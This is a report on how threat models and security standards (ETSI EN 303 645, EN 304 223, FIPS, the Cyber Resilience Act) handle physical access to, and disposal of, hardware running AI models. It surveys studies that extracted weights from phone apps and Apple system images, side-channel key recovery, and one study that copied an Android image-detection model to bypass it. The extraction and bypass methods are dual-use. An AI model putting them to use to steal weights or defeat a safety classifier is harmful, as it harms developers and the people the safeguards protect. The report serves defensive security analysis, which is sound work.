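# Physical access and decommissioning in the threat models of deployed AI models

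## Deployed models, physical access and the scope of a threat model

A deployed AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, running on particular hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND on preventing weight theft, describes them as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission and without the filters and usage limits on the developer's own service. The hardware has its own working life. People install, repair and move it, and eventually sell, return or scrap it.

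A threat model specifies what security specialists are protecting, which attackers they are protecting it from, what access those attackers have, and which stages of the system's life are covered. An attack is in scope if the threat model includes a claim about it. Otherwise it is out of scope, though it may still be possible. Threat models usually consider attackers who connect over a network. This report is about attackers who have physical access to the machine, including those who bought it second-hand.

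### One model family in four settings

Google's Gemini models, which vary considerably in size, run in all four settings considered here. In Google's own data centres, Google owns the machines, its staff and contractors have physical access to them, and Google decides what happens to retired drives.

When a model runs in a partner's cloud, another company makes those decisions. In January 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. By June, Apple was describing models that it had developed with Google and adapted for its devices and Private Cloud Compute, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026).

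It can be hard to tell from outside whether a developer or its partner operates a service. Customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can reach Anthropic's Claude models through the Claude Platform on AWS or through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that the two differ in features and in who operates the service, with Anthropic running the Claude Platform itself and processing the data outside AWS's boundary. Customers who know only that their contract is with AWS therefore can't tell whose rules govern the machine.

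Where the partner runs the machines, its rules on entry and disposal protect the weights. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, only employees and contractors with a business need may enter its data centres, staff escort every visitor, and AWS logs and audits its employees' physical access. AWS retires storage media using techniques from NIST 800-88, the US standards institute's guideline on sanitisation (making data unrecoverable for a stated level of effort). Amazon also says it sanitises retired racks of customer data, takes them apart, tests the components and returns the working ones to its inventory. Both accounts concern customer data. A developer's weights on the same drives would presumably get the same treatment, but a developer who cares about this would want written confirmation.

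The term "customer's server" can describe two different arrangements. In the product described in Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the customer procures, deploys and maintains hardware in a configuration certified by Google, and Google supplies and manages the software. The customer therefore owns the machine, controls the room it is in, and will eventually have to dispose of it. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced in December that Claude would run inside customers' own data centres for the first time, on installations called AWS AI Factories. With these, by contrast, the customer provides space and power, and AWS deploys and operates the rest. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) says that AWS supplies the chips, networking and storage, and that Claude had previously run only on servers operated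 by Anthropic or by cloud providers.

AWS Outposts, which also places AWS racks in customers' buildings, offers a documented parallel for how such an arrangement ends. When a customer gives up a rack, AWS sends a retrieval team to power it down, and either the customer or the team destroys a removable security key. AWS explains elsewhere that nobody can decrypt the data on the rack without that key.

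Some deployed models are stored on devices that anyone can buy. Google's Chrome browser downloads Gemini Nano, a small model in the Gemini family, to desktop computers, where Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) identified it as a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin. Chrome downloads, updates and purges the model in the background, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. But the computer's owner also owns the disk and can sell it without telling Google.

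| Setting | Who owns the hardware | Who can touch it | Who disposes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's data centre | Developer | Developer's staff and contractors | Developer |
| Partner's cloud | Partner | Partner's authorised staff, contractors and escorted visitors | Partner |
| Customer's site, partner's equipment | Partner supplies it | Partner's technicians and people the customer lets into the room | Partner retrieves it (on the Outposts pattern) |
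| Customer's site, customer's equipment | Customer | People the customer lets into the room | Customer |
| Consumer device | Buyer | Buyer, and anyone who borrows, repairs, finds or steals it | Whoever has it last |

Edge deployment places a model on or near the device that uses it, outside the data centres of the developer and its cloud partner. According to Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, the model provider and the customer then share the risk. Small models such as Gemini Nano are deployed this way, but strong models are also offered outside those data centres. Amazon advertises Claude's most intelligent models on the customer's premises through its AI Factories, and Infobae lists Opus and Fable among them.

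### Grades of access

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way for security teams to rate the severity of software flaws, includes a measure of how close an attacker has to get. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector* describes four levels: an attack may work from anywhere on a network, only from an adjacent network (such as within Bluetooth range or on the same local network), only through the ability to read, write or run things on the system itself, or only by physically touching it. The closer the attacker must get, the lower the score, on the assumption that far more people can reach a device across a network than can touch it.

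CVSS puts brief and persistent physical contact under a single value, which is too coarse here, so this account uses four grades of access instead. Remote access means reaching the system over a network, whether by sending the model inputs or by breaking into the machine. Brief physical access means minutes with the hardware, such as a visitor might get in a server room or a stranger might get with an unattended laptop, which is usually enough time to pull out a drive or plug something in but not much else. Sustained physical access means having the hardware long enough to open it, attach instruments and repeat failed attempts. The baseline for connected devices from ETSI, the European standards body, does not cover attacks that need sustained access.

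An attacker who owns the device has even more freedom. Owners can keep it offline, refuse its updates, and buy more units to destroy in testing, all unobserved. They also tend to have what CVSS calls local access, so they may not need to open the device to get the model's weights, which are in a file on their own disk.

The CVSS assumption about numbers also fails for mass-market products. Few people can get hold of a particular phone, but anyone with the money can buy one like it, and if the maker ships the same AI model to every customer, an attacker can study the copy on that phone instead. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) builds its threat model on this possibility. Its attacker takes apart an application's package files with off-the-shelf tools, recovers the model and its defences, and uses that knowledge against other people's devices running the same model. An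 attack can therefore require possession of a device to prepare but not to carry out, and a severity score that counts only the preparation will be too low.

### Stored, in transit and in use

Weights exist in three states: stored on a drive, in transit across a network or on a disk being transported, and in use in memory while a processor computes with them.

Encryption works well for data at rest and in transit because nobody needs to read the data in either state. The key can be kept elsewhere, so a thief who takes the drive can't read what is on it. The removable key on an AWS Outposts rack applies this idea. AWS warns customers to control who can reach the rack, because destroying the key, deliberately or by accident, can make the data irrecoverable for its owner too.

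A model in use is harder to protect. The processor multiplies the input by the weights to produce an answer, and it ordinarily needs the unencrypted weights to do so. The machine must therefore be able to decrypt the weights itself, and in an edge deployment the attacker may have physical possession of it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that encryption protects the database on disk and the request on the network, but a customer's prompt sits in memory as plaintext while the model processes it. Without further protection, the weights in memory are just as exposed. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but they are still far too slow for large models.

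The industry's main answer is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Google Cloud runs its on-premises Gemini models inside TEE-based virtual machines, and the *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* points to training on using them to protect weights and prompts in use. Before releasing a decryption key, a developer can also require attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about which software it is running.

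This helps a great deal against a nosy administrator. Against someone with instruments, it depends on whether the chip can keep its signing key secret. In September 2026, OPAQUE released an open standard for unlocking weights only on approved hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) noted a limit of the standard, which is that if an attacker extracts a key from the hardware, signatures made with it are as valid as any other.

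### Copying, altering, and reading what remains

Physical access can lead to three harms, which affect different people. An attacker may copy the model, which hurts the developer and, if the model is dangerous without its safeguards, possibly many others. An attacker may tamper with the model's weights, software or hardware to change how it behaves, which hurts whoever relies on the output. Or someone may read data left on the hardware, such as prompts, documents and passwords, which mostly hurts the customer.

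A defence against one threat can do little against others. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a conflict in which the model's owner fears that the hardware's operator will steal the weights, while the data's owner fears both of them. Products often serve only one side of this conflict. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE told Help Net Security that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, whereas his company's standard "protects the model from the customer". Both companies have a commercial interest in the conflict, since NVIDIA sells hardware and OPAQUE sells software to resolve it, but it follows from the ownership arrangements alone.

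The harms can also occur in sequence. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) studied an Android system service that detects sensitive images. They extracted its model from the device and manipulated it to bypass the detection. The copy was useful to them mainly for defeating the protection, rather than as a stolen product.

Published surveys divide the field differently. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, has categories for physical attacks, theft of intellectual property and tampering, so one category is a method and the other two are aims. Under physical attacks, it lists work that used the timing of a device's shared cache memory to infer a model's architecture and the dimensions of its input images, which made extraction up to 5.8 times more effective than a blind attempt. Because that attack produces a copy of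 the model, sorting by harm groups it with other ways of copying a model and makes it easier to see who is harmed.

Copying here always means physical extraction, which is obtaining weights or model structure from hardware in the attacker's possession. It excludes model theft in which the attacker sends many questions through the ordinary query interface and trains a second model on the answers. That method produces an imitation and requires an account but no hardware, and the developer can monitor the queries and block them. The two can look alike, since an attacker who has the device may also feed it chosen inputs, but physical extraction takes its information from the hardware or the files on it rather than from the model's answers.

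### How an attack comes to be out of scope

*No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on protecting the small AI chips in edge devices, sets out a short threat model. The asset is a proprietary model's parameters. The attacker has the device in hand while the model runs and knows the model's general settings but not the chip's internal design. The attacker can also feed the model chosen inputs while recording the device's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and information leaked this way is called a side channel. The defender is the developer, who controls training and the loading of the model onto the device. The paper excludes several other physical attacks on the ground that separate defences can deal with them. These include fault attacks, which disturb the hardware to force errors, and cold boot attacks, which recover what memory chips still hold after a restart.

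That exclusion is reasonable because a reader can check whether the product has those other defences. Exclusions in general rest on one of four grounds, each of which can fail.

Someone writing a threat model may judge a physical attack unlikely. That judgement depends on who can reach the hardware, and CVSS builds it into its scores. Until December 2026, it was reasonable to assume in a threat model for Claude that only staff of Anthropic or a cloud provider would have physical access to the machine. A threat model for an AI Factory in a bank's basement would need a new argument that the attack is unlikely, even if the old one was sound when it was written.

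They may hold another party responsible. Google's on-premises arrangement makes the customer responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware. This division is clear as long as the customer understands that looking after the hardware includes looking after someone else's weights. The danger is that each side assumes the other has dealt with disposal. Help Net Security adds that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of its own to enforce the contract.

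A threat model may exclude physical access because the defence would cost too much. Nobody is going to redesign a chip that is already in people's houses, so *No TPU Left Behind* has its defender change how the model learns, not the hardware. Excluding an attack because of cost relies on a judgement about how much the model is worth. The exclusion can be right for a model that sorts holiday photographs but wrong for a frontier model on the same kind of machine.

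A threat model may also omit an attack because no one considered it. Unlike the other grounds for exclusion, this one involves no reasoning to examine, yet it may look the same in the document. A threat model that never mentions resale could reflect a decision to accept the risk or a failure to think of it. A later reader can tell which it was, and notice when the reason no longer holds, only if the threat model states the exclusion and the reason for it.

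## What connected-device and AI security standards include and leave out

Makers of connected devices had to decide how to handle physical attacks before anyone was shipping language models on phones. One approach is ETSI's EN 303 645, a baseline standard for consumer devices. The current edition, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, was published in September 2024. It covers products such as baby monitors, door locks, smart speakers, televisions and home assistants, but not devices intended mainly for factories or healthcare.

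In the introduction, ETSI explains that the standard concentrates on the most widespread weaknesses, such as easily guessable passwords, and does not focus on attacks that are prolonged, sophisticated or need "sustained physical access to the device". The standard does not explicitly exclude these attacks, and ETSI adds that some uses may call for extra provisions after a risk assessment. But a manufacturer can conform to the standard without claiming anything about an attacker who opens the case and attaches instruments, so that attack is out of scope in practice.

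### Why ETSI drew the line there

The best-known attack on connected devices came over the internet. In 2016, malicious software called Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. Its operators then used the infected devices to flood servers with traffic.

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (TS 103 701, 2021) is the companion document for testing products against ETSI's consumer IoT standard. The typical attacker it describes wants to recruit a whole class of devices into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and use them to attack third parties. This attacker has no interest in any particular unit and will generally try another product if the first has no basic flaw. BSI's *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's federal office for information security, also warns that attackers can misuse compromised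 devices against other people's infrastructure.

Remote attacks are attractive because repeating them takes almost no effort. A default password that opens one camera opens every camera of that model. A physical attack usually has to start again with each device, and the attacker has to get hold of the device first, so physical attacks are poorly suited to building a botnet of several hundred thousand cameras.

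Cost probably mattered too, though ETSI does not list it among its reasons. The standard makes allowances for devices with little power, memory or processing capacity, and much of it is optional. An ETSI presentation counted 33 requirements and 35 recommendations in the 2020 edition, and manufacturers must record why they skip any recommendation. TS 103 701 also allows a supplier to test its own product. A small company that makes smart plugs could manage all this with its own engineers but would struggle to pay a specialist laboratory to take its chips apart.

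ETSI's choice also affects product labels and certification. The same presentation notes that Singapore's cybersecurity label and Finland's certification scheme build on EN 303 645, and ETSI elsewhere lists testing or certification services from TÜV Süd, TÜV Rheinland and several other companies. Unless a scheme adds its own physical tests, a buyer who sees its mark on a smart speaker learns very little about how well the speaker would resist physical tampering.

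### What the standard still requires of the hardware

The standard leaves out sustained access but still covers hardware. ETSI regularly synchronises it with a specification, TS 103 645. The January 2024 edition of that specification (ETSI, 2024) includes several provisions that make a brief physical attack harder or limit what an attacker gains from a longer one. In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

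Provision 5.4-1 requires a device to securely store any sensitive security parameters that it keeps when the power is off. These are mainly keys and passwords, which need protection against both reading and alteration. They also include public items, such as the key for checking software updates, which need protection only against alteration. In one of ETSI's examples, a thermostat keeps its Wi-Fi credentials in a tamper-protected microcontroller rather than in an external memory chip. Protecting secrets in working memory is optional.

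Provision 5.4-2 requires a device's built-in unique identity, if used for security, to resist tampering by physical, electrical or software means. This is more than a reader might expect from the introduction.

Engineers use debug interfaces to communicate with a device during development, and an attacker who finds one still working may be able to change the device's code. Provision 5.6-4A requires the manufacturer to disable these interfaces or protect them with authentication or access control. Provision 5.6-4B recommends physically protecting any debug ports, for instance behind a casing that opens only with tools. More generally, provision 5.6-3 recommends against exposing physical interfaces unnecessarily, so a USB socket meant only for power should not accept commands.

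Provision 5.4-4 requires that the secret keys a device uses to check software updates or to protect its communication with the maker's services be unique to that device. ETSI explains that if all the devices share a secret, its disclosure can enable large-scale attacks.

ETSI also expects devices to change owners. Provision 5.11-1 requires a simple way for users to erase all their data from the device. Erasure here means deliberately trying to make the data impractical to recover, for example by overwriting it. Ordinary deletion may only mark the space as free and leave the data in place until new data overwrites it.

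The definition of user data includes personal data, settings, passwords and logs generated from the user's activity, but excludes anything that was on the device before its first use. A reset therefore leaves a factory-installed model in place, and the next owner needs that model for the product to work. If the device has adapted a speech model to its owner's voice, the adaptation arguably counts as user data because it results from the user's activity, even though the underlying model does not.

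### How laboratories test these provisions

Under TS 103 701, the supplier fills in forms stating which provisions the product meets and how. A laboratory, which may be part of the supplier's organisation, reviews those claims on paper and, for most provisions, then checks the device against them. ETSI deliberately limits the depth of this work. It rules out invasive analysis of hardware and software modules, and the laboratory usually gives a pass if it finds no indication of a problem. The tests follow the 2020 edition of the standard, in which only provision 5.6-4 covered debug interfaces.

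| Provision | What it covers | Force | How TS 103 701 tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4-1 | Secure storage of keys and passwords | Required | Document review, then a basic check that the stated protection exists |
| 5.4-2 | Tamper resistance of a built-in identity | Required if the device uses one for security | Document review, then a check such as confirming that a secure chip is present |
| 5.4-4 | Unique keys for updates and communication | Required | Document review only |
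| 5.6-3 | Unneeded physical interfaces | Recommended | Check that the casing or a similar measure protects them |
| 5.6-4 (now 5.6-4A and 5.6-4B) | Debug interfaces | Disabling or protecting them is required | Check that accessible ones are off, using a standard cable |
| 5.7-1 | Checking software for changes at start-up | Recommended | Document review, possibly with a simple alteration to the software |
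| 5.11-1 | Erasure of user data | Required | Create data, erase it and look for what remains |

A casing is enough protection for a physical interface if an attacker would have to open or break it to reach the interface. A debug port counts as "accessible" if it can be used with a standard cable, and anything that requires a testing probe is outside the assessment. Both rules suit an attacker who has a few minutes alone with the device, but someone who has taken it home can open the casing.

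The erasure test has a similar limit. The laboratory might compare the device's configuration before and after erasure, which would catch a reset button that does nothing. But ETSI does not expect the laboratory to remove a memory chip and read it directly, so a device could pass the test while still holding data that its software can no longer read.

### A key from one light bulb

*IoT Goes Nuclear* (Ronen, O'Flynn, Shamir and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for one product, a physical attack could affect more than the device under attack. The case for leaving out sustained access assumes that such an attack affects only that device.

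Researchers studied Philips Hue smart lamps, which communicate by radio. The lamps used a shared secret key to decrypt software updates and verify them. The researchers recovered this key by measuring a lamp's power use while its chip worked with the key, using readily available equipment that cost a few hundred dollars. The key let them prepare an update that other lamps would accept as coming from Philips.

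To reach those lamps, the researchers needed both the key and a separate flaw in the radio software, which was supposed to accept certain commands only from very close by but could be fooled from much further away. They took over installed lamps from a moving car and from a drone. They argued that, with the key and the flaw, an infected lamp could infect its neighbours, and the infection could spread across a city that had enough lamps. They modelled the citywide spread but did not release anything to test it.

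The researchers carried out the physical part of this attack once, in a laboratory, on a lamp they were entitled to open, and did the rest remotely. A threat model that excluded attacks requiring sustained physical access would have missed the laboratory work that made the remote attack possible.

The baseline attacker in ETSI's TS 103 701 is a proficient person with public information about the product, less than a month, fewer than a hundred sample devices and any specialised equipment available at reasonable cost. The attack's instruments, worth a few hundred dollars, fit within that budget. The attack would still fall outside the assessment, because ETSI excludes "multi-medium" and highly sophisticated attacks along with invasive analysis. ETSI explains its modest baseline by the motive of its typical attacker, a botnet builder. But a botnet builder is also the person most interested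 in a shared update key, so here that motive is a reason to examine the hardware.

Provision 5.4-4 addresses this case well, because if each lamp has its own secret key, someone who extracts one can forge updates only for that lamp. ETSI also describes an alternative in which the device stores no secret for this purpose, only the manufacturer's public key, which can verify updates but can't create them. Every device can safely hold the same public key, since an attacker gains nothing by reading it.

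ETSI can therefore leave out sustained access at fairly low risk, provided that manufacturers follow 5.4-4. Unfortunately, TS 103 701 assesses 5.4-4 on documents alone. A supplier that described a shared key as unique, either dishonestly or because its engineers misunderstood a component, could pass unless the assessor found contrary evidence elsewhere in its documents. Comparing keys from two units would be a stronger test, but it might require the invasive work that ETSI wanted to spare small companies.

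### Why the same remedy does not work for weights

A factory can give each device a unique key at almost no cost because any random number of the right length will work. A trained model works because its weights have the specific values the developer paid to find, so a company that puts the same model on a million phones stores the same secret on every one.

The company can encrypt the model file differently for each phone, but the weights inside are still identical, so anyone who gets through the encryption on one phone has the weights from all of them. The company could also alter the weights slightly on each phone as a fingerprint, which might help it trace a leaked copy but wouldn't stop that copy from running.

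The argument about scale reverses when the attacker wants a model. Even a small cost per device deters a botnet builder, who needs many devices, but someone who wants a model needs only one and can spend the whole budget on it. ETSI's assumption that a frustrated attacker will move on to another product also fails in this case, because another manufacturer's product does not contain the same model.

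It is also doubtful that the consumer standard's rules on secrets apply to weights at all. ETSI defines a critical security parameter as confidential, security-related information whose disclosure or modification can compromise the security of the device. Under a note in TS 103 701, information does not count if its disclosure would compromise only some other asset, such as intellectual property. Copying a model that suggests replies to messages hurts the developer's business but leaves the phone as secure as before, so the rules on storing secrets would not cover that model's weights.

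A model that performs a security function, such as recognising faces for a door lock, may be an exception. If reading the model's weights helps a burglar make a picture that opens the door, disclosure does compromise the device, and the weights arguably qualify for secure storage under 5.4-1. A copied model helped Guyomard and colleagues bypass Android's image detector, which suggests that the burglar's approach is realistic. Even so, 5.4-4 would not require the weights to be unique to each device, since it covers only secrets for checking updates and protecting communication.

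A manufacturer could reasonably conform to EN 303 645 in every respect while its most valuable software sat in an ordinary file.

### Data removal under the Cyber Resilience Act

EN 303 645 is voluntary unless a law, contract or labelling scheme requires it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, binds manufacturers of hardware and software products that are sold in the EU and can connect to a device or network. The Act requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main requirements from 11 December 2027.

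From the later date, manufacturers will have to give users a secure and easy way to permanently remove all data and settings. If users can transfer the data to another product, the manufacturer must make the transfer secure. The product's instructions must also explain how to decommission it securely, including how to remove user data.

The Act's reference to "all data and settings" is probably meant to protect the seller's privacy while leaving the developer's model on the device for the buyer. The phrase sounds broader than ETSI's "user data", and read literally it might include a model installed at the factory. But the Act's duty about instructions refers to user data, and a rule that made people wipe everything their devices need to work would be odd.

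The Act's other requirements may do more to protect weights. Manufacturers must protect the confidentiality of stored data, "personal or other", and the Act's requirements follow from each manufacturer's risk assessment of its own product. This assessment has to consider how people will use the product and which assets need protection. A manufacturer with a valuable model on its devices could decide that physical extraction is a minor risk, but it would find it harder to justify not considering that risk at all.

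### Products whose evaluators do attack the hardware

Some industries routinely test products against physical attack. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data), has four security levels. At Level 1, a hardware module needs little more than production-grade components. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering, such as seals that show when someone has opened the module. At Level 3, a module with a removable cover must destroy the secrets inside when the cover is opened. Level 4 extends this to a protective envelope around the whole module and includes protection against attempts to force errors by disturbing the hardware. Buyers can choose a level to suit where the module will be used.

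Smart cards go through a different evaluation, the Common Criteria, in which specialists try to extract secrets from the chip by probing it, measuring its emissions and inducing faults. They score each attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment it took. TS 103 701 characterises its baseline attacker by much the same factors, but a payment card has to resist a more capable attacker, because the bank gives the card to a customer who may lose it or be a criminal, and the bank has no control over the card after that.

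PSA Certified, a scheme for the chips in connected devices, is closer to the products that EN 303 645 covers. At Level 2, the laboratory concentrates on software attacks against the chip's root of trust, the part that the rest of the device's security depends on. Level 3 adds physical attacks, including side channels and fault injection. ETSI reports that the scheme's backers have mapped it to EN 303 645, and TS 103 701 allows a laboratory to consider outside evidence, such as the certification of a secure chip. But conformity with EN 303 645 does not amount to a Level 3 result, so a device maker who wants resistance to physical attack has to choose a chip that has passed Level 3.

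These schemes work partly because a key takes up only a few dozen bytes and can stay inside one hardened chip for as long as it exists. Model weights can take up gigabytes. A Level 3 chip that holds their decryption key protects the weights in storage, but not in use, when they are in ordinary memory outside the area the laboratory tested.

### The European standard for AI security

ETSI wrote a separate standard for AI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. It covers AI systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI. It sets out 13 principles across five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. ETSI gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

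None of its provisions mentions physical access. It also has no equivalent of the sentence in EN 303 645 that excludes sustained access, so a reader can't tell whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight.

The general provisions partly cover physical access. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. Under 5.1.3-1.1, this has to include risks from new configuration options introduced at any stage of the system's life. A developer that starts offering its model on customers' own servers has arguably introduced one. But the attacks that ETSI suggests for threat modelling are data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), model inversion and membership inference (both ways to learn about training data from a model's behaviour). A team that considers only those examples will miss attacks that rely on physical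 access to the servers.

Provision 5.2.1-4.2 of the AI standard requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place for model weights that could be confidential. This goes further than EN 303 645, whose definition of a secret excludes a model that matters only as intellectual property. But the word "proportionate" leaves much room for interpretation, and the duty applies only to developers. A bank running a licensed model on a server in its basement would be a "system operator", ETSI's term for an organisation that deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure. System operators have general duties to secure their assets and control access to models, but the provision on weights does not mention them.

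Two ETSI provisions address model copying by people with an account, but neither helps when the customer has the model file. Provision 5.2.2-2 suggests limiting how fast customers can query a model, so that they can't easily reverse engineer it. Provision 5.2.5-4 recommends checking that outputs do not reveal non-public aspects of the model.

To guard against tampering, provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they give to others. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and changing the file changes the value, so a customer can confirm that a model arrived intact. This protection depends on the person checking the hash being honest. An attacker who controls the machine can check the genuine file, load an altered one and report that the check passed.

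Provision 5.1.3-2 may be the most useful one for edge deployment. Developers must tell system operators about any AI security threats they find but can't resolve, and operators must tell end-users. A developer that can't stop a customer's determined employee from extracting weights could treat this as a duty to disclose that risk. The customer could then lock the room or decline to host the model. Disclosure would also keep each side from assuming that the other has secured the hardware.

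### End of life in the AI standard

EN 304 223 gives disposal its own phase and principle, making it more prominent than in many security documents. The principle, "Ensure proper data and model disposal", has two provisions, one for transfer and one for decommissioning.

ETSI's Provision 5.5.1-1 requires developers and operators who transfer or share ownership of training data or a model to involve the data custodians, who control permissions for the data, and to securely dispose of the assets. The wording is slightly puzzling, since someone who shares ownership presumably wants to keep a copy. ETSI explains that disposal prevents security problems from passing from one instance of an AI system to another.

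Under provision 5.5.1-2, developers and operators who decide to decommission a model or system must involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". The provision does not specify whether "applicable data" includes weights. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and the principle's title mentions model disposal, so a sensible operator would delete them. But elsewhere ETSI treats data and models as different things, referring to "training data and/or a model" in the previous provision and to "training data or model weights" in 5.2.1-4.2. An operator who wiped the customer records and settings but left the weights on the drive could therefore argue that it had complied.

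ETSI does not define secure deletion in the AI standard either. The consumer specification at least distinguishes marking space as free from making data impractical to recover. The AI standard defines "sanitisation", but as cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors and malicious content, not as wiping drives.

The decommissioning provision applies when someone decides to retire a model or a system, but hardware often leaves service while both stay in use. For example, a technician may replace a failing drive, or a company may move its model to newer machines and sell the old ones. Other provisions on protecting assets could still cover the old hardware, but the decommissioning provision does not clearly cover it.

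ETSI addresses the end-of-life phase to developers and system operators, so it does not cover an end-user who sells a laptop with a model on it. EN 303 645 gives the owner of a consumer device a way to erase user data, but that does not include a factory-installed model. If someone sells a smart speaker with a built-in model, EN 303 645 covers erasing their recordings, but neither standard clearly requires anyone to remove the weights.

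### Guides and other frameworks

Two ETSI companion documents can help an organisation interpret vague provisions in EN 304 223, but they cannot add to its requirements. According to ETSI, TR 104 128 is a guide with implementation examples, and TS 104 216 explains how to evaluate AI systems against the standard. ETSI lists both as informative references, which an organisation does not need for conformance. Even if a guide recommended wiping weights from every retired drive, an operator could ignore the advice and point to the words "applicable data" in the standard. An assessor who follows TS 104 216 still has to judge the operator against the provision as written. Only an amendment to the standard, or a contract that names weights and storage media, would remove the doubt.

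The ETSI standard seems to have inherited these gaps from the voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the UK government published in January 2025 and took to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. The final version's definition of end-users still refers to expectations set by "the voluntary Code". Both documents have the same 13 principles and essentially the same provisions on disposal, so an organisation that follows both gets no more guidance on weights or physical access than if it followed one.

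In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on control overlays for securing AI systems. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, for a particular kind of system. The proposed uses range from generative AI assistants to the work of AI developers. The catalogue already has controls for entry to buildings and equipment rooms, and for sanitising storage media before disposal or reuse. To cover retired drives, an AI overlay would only need to include the existing sanitisation controls and make clear that the information they protect includes model weights. Both sets of controls are written for organisations that manage their own premises, so they suit a data centre or a customer's server room much better than a phone.

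MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, deals most directly with models on phones. Its entry on model distribution warns that deploying models to edge devices can increase the attack surface, and suggests serving them from the cloud to reduce an adversary's access. This is good advice for developers who have the choice, but it is less useful when the product has to work without a connection, or when the customer bought an on-premises system because its data may not leave the building. The entry does in effect identify the risk as a consequence of deploying the model there, which neither ETSI standard does.

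## Copying a model from a device the attacker holds

A developer's risk in putting a model on other people's hardware depends on how hard the model is to copy. If the weights are in an ordinary file, the attacker can copy the file. If the file is encrypted, the attacker can run the software and copy the model from memory after it is decrypted. An attacker who is locked out of the software may still be able to read the memory chips directly, or work out the model from the device's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Each of these methods takes more effort than the one before, and the effort rises so steeply by the end that which methods are worth trying depends on the model's size.

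### Reading an unprotected file

An attacker who can read an unencrypted model file can copy it. If the model ships inside an app, the attacker doesn't need a phone, because anyone can download the app's package and unpack it.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how often an attacker could copy an unencrypted model from an Android app. They collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the phone. They judged whether a model was encrypted by how random its file looked, since encrypted data looks almost perfectly random and ordinary weights don't. In 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41%, the models had no encryption. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where 26% of the machine learning apps used it, compared with 66% in the largest of the three collections, from the Chinese store 360 Mobile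 Assistant.

Those figures are several years old, but later work on Android suggests the same conclusion. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 apps. It also describes DeMistify, a tool that automatically generates scripts for reusing an app's model and succeeded for 1,250 of 1,511 apps. The second result matters because a copied file is of little use to someone who can't run it. It also shows why scrambling the labels inside a model is weak protection, since a thief can run the model without understanding it. Sun and colleagues counted only encrypted models as protected.

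Apple's own system models are partly exposed too. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, gathered 1,137 model files and bundles from the system software of Apple's phones, tablets, television boxes and computers. The operating system uses these models for jobs such as filtering text messages, predicting battery charging and analysing photos. In 368 of them, they found learned parameters with no encryption that their tool could recognise. Part of this count is uncertain because 43 of the 281 raw weight files passed only a weak test that a run of identical numbers would also pass. Those 43 files make up more than half of the data by size.

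Much of the collection came from system images that Apple distributes publicly, so an attacker could read many of these models without owning an Apple device. Apple does not document the compiled format, which slowed the researchers but did not stop them. They rebuilt 155 of 855 compiled bundles so that standard desktop tools could load them, and another 566 ran through Apple's runtime. The three reports they filed with Apple concerned other findings, so it is unclear from Apple's replies whether it considers readable weights a security problem.

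A developer can prevent this kind of copying by encrypting the model file or keeping the model on a server. Watermarking, which *THEMIS* (2025) proposes for models already on people's devices, could only help an owner prove afterwards that a copy is theirs.

### Language models in phones and browsers

Most of the models in these studies are small. Those that Sun and colleagues describe individually range from 60 KB to 20 MB. Language models are much larger, but developers package them in much the same way. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) describes a demonstration Android app with a 286 MB language model inside its package. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile app whose premium tier runs Gemma 4 E2B, a file of about 2.6 GB. Google publishes the Gemma models for anyone to download, so a thief would gain nothing by copying Gemma 4 E2B from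 a phone. A developer with a secret model could package it the same way, but would lose much more if someone copied it.

Two widely distributed proprietary models are similar in size. *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists versions of Gemini Nano with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Apple's on-device language model has about three billion parameters, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025).

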